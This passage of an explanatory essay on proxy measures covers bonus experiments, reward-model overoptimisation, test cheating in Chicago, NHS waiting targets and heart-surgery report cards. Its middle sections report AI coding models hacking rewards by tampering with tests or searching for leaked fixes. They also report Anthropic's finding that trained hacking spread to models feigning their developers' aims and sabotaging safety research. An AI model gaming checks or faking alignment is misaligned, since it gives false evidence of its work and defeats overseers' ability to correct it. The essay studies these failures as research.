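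In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues offer another reason why quality sometimes survives. They argue that workers often do not know how closely an employer can check their work. An employer who offers piece rates may seem confident of spotting bad work, which leads workers to take more care. They support this with laboratory and field experiments. The effect depends on workers' uncertainty, so it may fade as they learn that nobody is checking.

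Bonuses can also have little effect. A randomised trial in Nashville, Tennessee, offered middle-school maths teachers up to $15,000 a year for their pupils' results and found no overall improvement. In a trial across 350 Tanzanian schools, bonuses had weak effects alone but clearly raised scores when combined with a grant for the school. Teachers apparently needed materials as well as an incentive. If scores do not change after a school introduces a bonus, the target may be harmless, or staff may lack the means to meet it.

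Results are better when the measure is close to the goal. Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, in *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, worked with a large retail chain and varied whether store managers received information about a profit figure, pay that depended on it, or both. Information and pay each raised profits significantly. The study did not find that either made the other more effective, although standard economic theory predicts this. They suggest that both worked partly by directing managers' attention to profit. Attention to one number was useful here because the owners wanted profit.

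### From short tasks to institutions

A session of the beer game lasts about 90 minutes, and choosing a water treatment takes less time. People in institutions have more time to learn and colleagues who can correct them. They also have more to gain from a high score and more time to find ways to get one. Short experiments could therefore overstate honest mistakes and understate manipulation.

Experience seems to help somewhat. Dörner (1990) describes an experiment by Harald Schaub and Stefan Strohschneider that compared 45 executives with students on a simulated development project. The executives did better, although the problem was unfamiliar to both groups. But Sterman's players included both executives and students, and every team produced the same kind of swings.

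Sterman also looked for these swings outside the laboratory. In American production data from 1947 to 1987, output of raw materials fluctuated more than output of consumer goods, much as factory orders did in the game. Yet he thinks it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have ordered. He attributes the swings in the real economy to firms knowing their own plans but not those of their competitors. When office rents rise, for example, many developers start buildings at once without knowing how much space the others will add. Players in the game made poor use of information they had, but these firms lack the information, so training managers to remember their own orders would do little to reduce the swings.

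The evidence on surrogation has a similar limit. Experimenters can show that a measure displaces a goal in an artificial firm, but in real firms people use measures alongside meetings, habits and stated values. In August 2026, FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* described two case studies in the medical devices industry, where managers had to reconcile demands for low cost, high quality and good service. They used their companies' values to interpret the measures and keep the larger goals in view. Two cases cannot show how common this is or whether it improves results. But these managers could discuss what a number meant before acting on it, which most laboratory tasks leave out.

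## Experiments with learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. For some tasks a simple check can supply the reward, such as whether software passes its tests. No such check exists for whether an answer is helpful, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. This *reward model* supplies the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

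A reward model is a proxy for what people would prefer. With a learning system, researchers can choose the goal, build the proxy from it and control how strongly the system optimises the proxy, whereas in the experiments on bonuses they could do little more than offer or withhold an incentive. But a goal that a computer can calculate at every step is usually simpler than anything people care about.

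### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that several later studies copied. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They used it to score pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

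They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the original model, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
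- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation cuts into the gain. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can work out what each extra answer buys. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
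| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, while the gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers and then declines slowly. With these values, it would take about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

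Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. The size of the language model seemed to matter little, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

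They also calculated, but did not test, the effect of replacing the proxy during training. If developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the formula implies the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, four stages would raise it from 5.4 to 8.2. This result supports revising a proxy along the way, but it assumes each new reward model is as good as the last.

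The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest model of the discrepancy, in which the error is normally distributed and independent of the goal. Under that model, the goal would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. With best-of-n, damage from training cannot explain the fall, because selection leaves the language model unchanged.

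The main caveat is that the gold standard was itself a model. The experiment compares a small model's scores with a large model's, so it cannot detect where the large model misjudges what people want. People also sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiment leaves out this source of error. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating the curves to models that could.

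Reward models also go wrong outside such experiments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a recent case at OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to otherwise similar answers. Models trained with it learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI used their answers to train newer models. Several models ended up mentioning the creatures excessively.

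### How general the curve is

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall with different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with the language model GPT-4 judging quality. These methods still rely on a proxy, because the comparisons are a limited sample of what people prefer. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

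Developers also want to know how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough rule for the best achievable gain in the goal:

gain ∝ √(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is smaller, more optimisation would help. If log M is smaller, extra pressure yields nothing more and risks a decline. Data help very slowly under this rule, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the limit by only about 40 per cent.

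They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. Log M fit almost as well as √log M for that proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

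Their proof also helps explain why the goal declines in experiments. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected value given the data and gives an average score to answers the data do not cover. Raising the expected score of such a proxy raises the expected goal by the same amount, so more optimization pressure never lowers the expected goal, which stops rising when the data run out. A decline therefore requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the evidence justifies, as when a reward model extrapolates from long answers and scores very long ones even higher.

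### The angle between proxy and goal

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward when nobody has designed the proxy to fail. They used small simulated worlds, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge, in which they could calculate the true reward of any policy. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

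Karwowski and colleagues measure the effect by rescaling the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is the highest true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. A drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. In the rest, no lower level of pressure gave a higher true reward than full pressure. They call the effect pervasive, but also "common (albeit not universal)", which fits the figure better. The percentage includes drops of any size and would change with a different mix of worlds and proxies.

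They explain the effect geometrically. A policy determines how often the program takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy reward's direction until it meets a face, then along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward.

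A walk across a field shows the same thing in two dimensions. The walker starts in the south-west corner. The goal is to get as far east as possible, but the walker follows a proxy equal to metres east plus metres north. The proxy's direction is north-east, 45 degrees from the goal's. A straight fence runs from the southern edge, 3 metres east of the corner, to a point on the northern edge 1 metre east and 4 metres north of the corner.

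| Position | Metres east (goal) | Metres north | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the walker meets the fence | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Northern end of the fence | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Up to the fence, each step raises both proxy and goal. Along the fence, each metre gained north means losing half a metre east, so the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls. On Karwowski and colleagues' scale the drop is one-third, because the goal falls by 1 metre out of a possible 3. A smaller angle between proxy and goal makes such a fall less likely. More pressure makes it more likely, because the path meets more faces and each change of direction may lead away from the goal.

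A drop in the proxy's rate of gain is a warning sign. The walker gains 1.41 units of proxy per metre before the fence and only 0.45 along it. Under Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, the designer specifies θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the goal, and stops optimizing when the rate of gain falls below the highest possible rate multiplied by sin θ. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1.0, so the walker stops at the fence.

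If θ is correct, the rule halts before any goal within that angle of the proxy can start to fall. It prevented every drop in the simulations, and it does not require anyone to observe the goal while it runs. But because it is designed for the least favourable goal within the angle, it can stop too early for other goals. If the walker should have gone north, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, stopping at the fence would give 2 metres when 4 were possible. Across the simulations, the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Only about one case in five had a drop to prevent, so designers would often lose reward without preventing a drop.

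The guarantee also fails if θ is too small. A walker who trusted the proxy to within 10 degrees would have a threshold of about 0.25 and would follow the fence to its end. Choosing θ takes some knowledge of the goal, such as expert judgements of a sample of policies. The rate of gain is also hard to calculate in a large system, because it depends on how often the policy takes each action in each state. The rule suits cases where a decline would be far worse than a missed gain.

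### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using Gao and colleagues' design and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the examples. In half of the set-ups, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to roughly match how often human judges disagree.

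They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined with either of the last two methods, which are more cautious. It declined under the mean when the data was mislabelled, because one badly mistaken model can pull the mean upwards. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with mislabelled ones, compared with a typical single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score.

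Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. For each task and model size they built 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs (the first stage, in which a model learns from general text) and five fine-tuning runs on each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The 25 models form a Rashomon set of the kind Breiman described, and optimising against them reveals differences that do not show up in their test accuracy.

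Ensembles of reward models did best when they combined different pretraining runs. In one summarising task, summaries selected using these ensembles beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single models. But all of the ensembles had some faults in common. On a task that rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, against about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

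A little algebra shows why more models of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose each reward model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of k models then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and a thousand would reduce it only to just over 0.5. Taking the lowest score does not remove the error the models share either, because if all five overrate lists by at least a point, the lowest score is also at least a point too high. Optimisation then makes this error worse by favouring the answers that every model overrates, since disagreement between the models has already ruled out the others.

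The models share errors because they learned from the same comparisons. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, for instance, and every model extended that pattern to lengths that the data did not cover. Coste and colleagues' proxies also shared data and pretraining, but the labels came from a gold model, which may have been easier to imitate than people. Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling* got similar results with one model that had three output layers and with three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews these methods, notes that a single model can still inherit systematic biases and cites work on the need for diversity among reward signals. Ensembles that use fewer resources often share more of their parts, which makes that diversity harder to get.

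### Reward hacking in recent models

Developers now train coding models largely on tasks that a program can check. In a typical task, the model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and earns a reward if the repaired project passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct repair. In *reward hacking*, a learning system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by interfering with the tests or looking up the answer instead of working it out.

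How often this happens depends greatly on the task. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's model o3 before its release. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those problems o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the scoring function on RE-Bench may have been easier to bypass because the model could see all of it, but says the difference could also come from harder tasks or from the software that ran the model.

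*SpecBench* (2026) reports higher rates for three later models, including GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows both sets of results, with the RE-Bench figure calculated from METR's ratio.

| Evaluation | Task | Share of runs with hacking |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 | HCAST | 0.7% |
| METR, o3 | RE-Bench | About 30% |
| *SpecBench*, three models | Kernel-Bench (fast code for graphics processors) | 78.5% |
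| *SpecBench*, three models | ALE-Bench (contest problems in optimisation) | 44.1% |

The table does not show a trend over time, because the tasks and probably the definitions of hacking differ. More usefully, *SpecBench* found that the gap between the proxy and real performance widened as the models took more steps, as one would expect if the number of steps is a form of optimisation pressure. The severity of hacks also varied separately from their frequency. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on Kernel-Bench, at 70.5 per cent, but had the largest average gaps.

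It can be hard to tell whether a model has cheated or found an unusual solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. The design makes cheating easy to count, but models cannot pass these tasks honestly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they cheat in ordinary work.

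In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the official fix for each task and counted attempts to find it. He ran nine coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, three times each on 20 tasks from large open-source projects. The models had no network access and could read files but not change them. Nearly all of them looked for the official fix at some point, usually after an honest attempt to solve the task had stalled. They rarely looked for it on easy problems, and more models did so on harder ones.

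Gui chose the tasks because they were difficult enough to provoke hacking, so his results do not show how often it happens in general. His most serious category also includes listing the software libraries on the machine, which an engineer might do for honest reasons when a project fails to build. He believes the models learned this behaviour from training tasks that accidentally contained the answers, but he did not train any models, so this remains a hypothesis.

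Training on rewarded runs could plausibly teach a model to solve easy problems and to search for leaked answers to hard ones. Suppose the model finds a leaked answer in 2 per cent of runs, whether the task is easy or hard. If it solves an easy task honestly in half of the runs, leaked answers account for only about 4 per cent of the rewarded runs. If it solves a hard task honestly in 0.5 per cent of runs, they account for 80 per cent.

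### Whether hacking spreads, and what reduces it

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported in 2025 that reward hacking could lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to hack, through prompts or extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks that the company had used in production. The model learned to hack, and in separate tests it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of hacking, the results show that hacking can lead to such behaviour but do not measure how often it would in ordinary training.

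Their remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions explicitly permit the unwanted behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the behaviour to the special instructions, so the model is less likely to repeat it under normal ones. At Anthropic, the method weakened the link between hacking and broader misbehaviour but did not make hacking less frequent in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models used a loophole almost every time in training when an instruction permitted it, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. The drawback is that a model that uses a loophole on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the real task.

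The method has been less reliable in other studies. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but cites work in which it protected only partially against reward hacking. The paper also cites a finding that sentences resembling the training instruction can bring back the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite.

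Other remedies have done worse. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character training, which tries to give a model lasting values or rules, on an open model from OpenAI. It did not prevent the resulting models from hacking when they were then trained on coding tasks that allowed it. In *SpecBench*, a countermeasure called retrospection lowered the rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent at one setting, but slightly higher and lower settings made no improvement. On ALE-Bench, one version raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

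Asking a model to use only the intended methods may not stop it from hacking a task. In a test that MIRI reproduces, the rate of hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions and 95 per cent when they also asked for only those methods that the task's designer had probably intended. If models hacked simply because they misunderstood what people wanted, the added request should have reduced the rate.

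### Runs in which proxy and goal rise together

High rates of hacking do not prove that optimisation has made a system worse. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of its tasks before training and never hacks. After training, it solves 60 per cent honestly and passes another 10 per cent by hacking. The proxy (tasks passed) now exceeds the goal (tasks solved honestly) by 10 points, but the model solves twice as many tasks honestly as before. The widening gap in *SpecBench* is compatible with this outcome. To show proxy failure, researchers would have to find that models produce less correct work as optimisation pressure increases.

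Some studies have found that performance on the goal keeps improving as a system optimises a proxy for it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a set of human preferences, then optimised a language model against one and used the other to measure quality. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Either weak optimisation of an imperfect proxy or strong optimisation of a proxy with harmless errors would produce this result.

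Eisenstein and colleagues object that the two reward models in Bai's experiment had the same pretraining data and so probably shared some mistakes. Their own results support the objection. They evaluated the same optimised language models with both a reward model trained on the same preferences as the proxies and a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more cases in which quality fell as optimisation continued. Progress towards a goal can therefore appear to continue throughout a run because the measure of it has the same faults as the proxy.

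Performance on the goal can also fall for reasons other than the proxy. Reinforcement learning may damage a language model's abilities regardless of what it rewards. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model on random rewards until it has moved as far from the original as the first copy did. If the second copy's quality fell by as much, the proxy would not be the cause.

Gao and colleagues' formula allows a stricter test because it predicts where the gold score will peak. Researchers could estimate α and β under light optimization pressure, calculate the predicted peak for best-of-n selection, d = α/(2β), and then optimize well past it. If the gold score kept rising, and a judge independent of the proxy's training data confirmed the improvement, the result would count against the formula and against expecting a decline from optimizing that proxy.

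## Statistical studies of targets in institutions

Researchers who study targets in schools and hospitals can seldom decide who gets the target. They have to estimate what would have happened without it by looking at another country, other states, or classrooms that show no sign of trouble. Most disputes about the results concern this comparison.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics, every May. From 1996, schools could make pupils with poor scores repeat a year, and the district could put weak schools on probation. After the exam, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets, erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, before sending them to the district's central office.

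Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms in which staff had gone further and changed wrong answers to right ones. They had the individual answers of pupils in the third to seventh grades from 1993 to 2000, and they ranked classrooms on two indicators. One was a large gain in scores that disappeared the following year:

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²,

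where ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71. With an excellent teacher, pupils keep most of what they learned, so a class might rank at 0.95 and then 0.60, for a score of 1.06.

The other indicator combined four signs of tampering in the answers themselves. The most telling was that pupils gave identical answers to a block of consecutive questions, when their backgrounds and past scores made those answers unlikely. Another was that a class missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

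Unusual answer patterns and unusual score changes can each occur by chance, and any cut-off for "suspicious" is arbitrary. Jacob and Levitt therefore used the relation between the two indicators. Among classrooms with ordinary answers, those with slightly odder answers were only slightly more likely to have unusual score changes. Among classrooms with the oddest answers, the frequency of unusual score changes rose sharply. If the ordinary relation implied that 60 of the 1,000 classrooms with the oddest answers should have unusual score changes, and 200 did, they would attribute the extra 140 to cheating.

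Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated on at least one of four tests in between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year, depending on the cut-offs. Good teaching could be another explanation, since a teacher who drills certain topics may produce both similar answers and large gains. To test their method, they applied it to imaginary classes of randomly shuffled pupils and found no cheating. They also persuaded the district to retest some classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms and held up in the others, which is hard to explain by good teaching.

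The true rate is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested the method on answer sheets they had altered themselves. When they changed six answers for half of a class, it detected fewer than 60 per cent of the altered classes, and when they changed three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected 4 per cent. They also left out teachers who filled in blank answers at random, a practice that seemed common.

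Some staff had cheated before the 1996 policy, so the estimate does not measure the policy's effect. The change in cheating over time is better evidence of the target's effect. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the rest, where the policy had changed the stakes much less. This pattern is evidence against a general decline in honesty, which would have affected both groups.

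Cheating distorted the city's average score less than the headlines suggested. In Jacob and Levitt's example, pupils in a class suspected of cheating gained 1.7 years of learning in one year, about 0.7 more than normal. If 5 per cent of classrooms did the same, the city's average would rise by only 0.035 of a year. The average could therefore remain a reasonable guide even if the scores of individual classrooms were worthless.

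### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 a patient in England could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation in the National Health Service. Under a policy that critics called "targets and terror", the government lowered the maximum in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It also gave each hospital trust a published star rating that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs.

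Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008). Scotland had a similar tax-funded health service but did not adopt England's target regime. For each country, they calculated the change in the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, though the size of the difference varied between them. In a 2010 paper, they looked for the neglect of unmeasured work that the multitask model predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health.

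The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both countries, but not the effect of other English reforms, such as new treatment centres run by private firms. Records falsified to show shorter waits would also look like real reductions.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of falsification and other gaming of targets. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and about a third of the services "corrected" their recorded times to meet the limit. In 2001 auditors reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients. Staff at the Bristol Eye Hospital met the target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

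These findings are compatible with Propper's. About a million people were on English waiting lists, so 6,000 altered records could not have produced the fall unless auditors missed most of the falsification. Bevan and Hood argued that nobody could estimate how much of the improvement was genuine, because the government had never set up a systematic audit of the figures.

The target for emergency departments was that patients should spend no more than four hours there. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within the limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69 per cent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but there is little reason for them to underestimate their waits more in 2004–05 than two years before. Waits probably did get shorter, though by less than hospitals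 claimed.

### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from coronary bypass operations for individual hospitals and surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues, who had worked on New York's programme, reported that the state's adjusted rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992.

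A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Adjusting the rate for patients' risk removes the reward for turning them away only if the official form records everything the surgeon can see. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying if they have surgery and 20 with a 10 per cent risk, but the form puts the second group's risk at 5 per cent. The surgeon considers refusing ten of the high-risk patients, who would face a 15 per cent risk of dying without surgery.

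| | Operates on all 100 | Refuses ten high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, according to the form | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average deaths in surgery | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Deaths in surgery relative to the form | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| Average deaths among all 100 patients | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The surgeon's rating improves while more patients die.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They followed all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, including those who had no surgery, because studying only surgical patients would have missed the ones whom surgeons refused. They then compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

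After the report cards appeared, bypass surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania operated on healthier patients, on average, than they had before, relative to surgeons in other states. They also operated more often overall, mainly because they treated more of the healthier patients. Very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better for them. But the costs of care rose, and outcomes for the sicker patients worsened. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

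Eric Peterson and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 1998 study. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 per cent among elderly patients in New York, compared with 19 per cent nationally, and access to surgery did not seem to suffer. These death rates cover only patients who had surgery, so choosing healthier patients could explain part of the fall. Dranove's comparison avoids this problem, but it depends on the assumption that heart care in the two states would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere. It also ends in 1994, too soon to show whether surgeons improved later or the states refined their adjustments.

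### High grades and remedial mathematics in San Diego

Until 2020 the University of California considered applicants' scores on the SAT or ACT, two national admission tests, along with their high-school grades. Its governing board then voted, against the advice of a faculty task force, to drop the tests starting with students who entered in 2021. According to UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025), the number of first-year students whose mathematics was below high-school level grew nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, reaching about one in eight of all first-year students. About one in twelve was below middle-school level. The working group first gave this last figure as one in eight and later corrected it.

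In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in Math 2, the most basic course, had a perfect average in high-school mathematics, and the group's average was A-minus, according to an essay in Palladium. Of the students below middle-school level, 94 per cent had gone beyond the minimum courses the university requires. Among enrolled students, the correlation between mathematics grades and placement results was only about 0.25.

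Part of the thirtyfold increase comes from a change in measurement. *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, from the UCSD Department of Mathematics, gives the yearly figures. In the table, "high-need schools" are California public schools where more than 75 per cent of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care.

| Autumn | Courses below high-school level or covering it (Math 2 and 3B) | All courses below calculus | Students from high-need schools |
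|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 2.5% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 11.8% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

The jump in 2024 came mainly from the department's decision to raise the standard for entering precalculus, after 34 per cent of one precalculus class had failed. The higher standard moved many students who would previously have qualified into a new course, Math 3B. An article by the organisation Just Equations had blamed the jump on a ban on calculators in the placement exam. The department replied that a ban should also have kept more students out of calculus, but the share of students below calculus fell that year.

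The earlier rise, from 32 students in remedial courses in 2020 to 390 in 2022, is harder to dismiss because the placement exam and the department's rules stayed the same. But more students may have had to take the exam because fewer had an SAT score that let them skip it.

Dropping the tests is a plausible cause. For more than two decades the department had found that the SAT mathematics score was the best single predictor of placement. Without it, admissions staff also relied somewhat more on grades. The correlation between students' weighted grade rank within their school and the score from the university's readers rose from 0.72 for the 2020 class to 0.79 for the 2021 class. Dropping the tests was also meant to attract more applicants, and the number of Californians applying to the university rose by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Some of the students who would not have applied before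 may have been the least prepared.

Other facts suggest that dropping admissions tests does not fully explain the rise in unprepared students at UC San Diego. The UC San Diego working group notes that admissions staff had never used test scores "in a robust manner". The university also dropped the tests just as the pandemic closed schools and teachers relaxed their grading. Every campus dropped them, but in a survey the other mathematics departments reported that the number of students unready for precalculus had only doubled or tripled. San Diego's relative increase looks larger partly because it started from so few students, but its department also believes the problem there is much worse.

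San Diego differed in doubling its intake from high-need schools in 2022, when the pandemic had set those schools back furthest. The UCSD Department of Mathematics adds that more than 80 per cent of the campus's majors require some mathematics. But the change in intake explains only part of the increase in remedial enrolment. In 2021 about 12 per cent of students from high-need schools needed remedial courses, compared with 1.3 per cent of other students. By 2025 the figures had risen to 32 and 6.9 per cent. If both rates had stayed at their 2021 levels, the mix of schools in 2025 would have put 3.4 per cent of students in remedial courses, not 11.8. By the same calculation, the new mix accounts for about half of the increase between 2021 and 2022. Most of the later increase came from rising rates in both groups. The most likely causes are the pandemic, weaker information about applicants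 and the new placement standard.

For 2025, the campus tried to fix the problem with the information it still had. It calculated a separate average for mathematics grades and rejected some applicants who had weaker overall ratings, low mathematics averages and plans to study subjects that require calculus. It estimates that this excluded several hundred people. It also raised its admission standard somewhat for applicants from high-need schools. The number of students in remedial courses still did not fall, which suggests that giving more weight to a weak indicator does not make up for the loss of another.

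Even so, the correlation of 0.25 makes grades look less useful than they are. It covers only admitted students, nearly all of whom had high grades, and a correlation shrinks when the scores hardly vary. Among all applicants, grades may still separate strong students from weak ones. The university could measure what the tests would have added by giving one to a random sample of new students and counting how many of those in remedial courses the test would have identified.

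### Token targets and coding benchmarks

In 2026 the press reported that staff at technology firms were inflating their use of AI to meet usage targets. The firms measured use in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Tokens cost money, so such a target rewards staff for spending the firm's money whether or not they produce anything. The reports show that some people padded their use, but not how common this was. A firm could find out by comparing teams with and without a target and checking whether the extra tokens led to more finished work.

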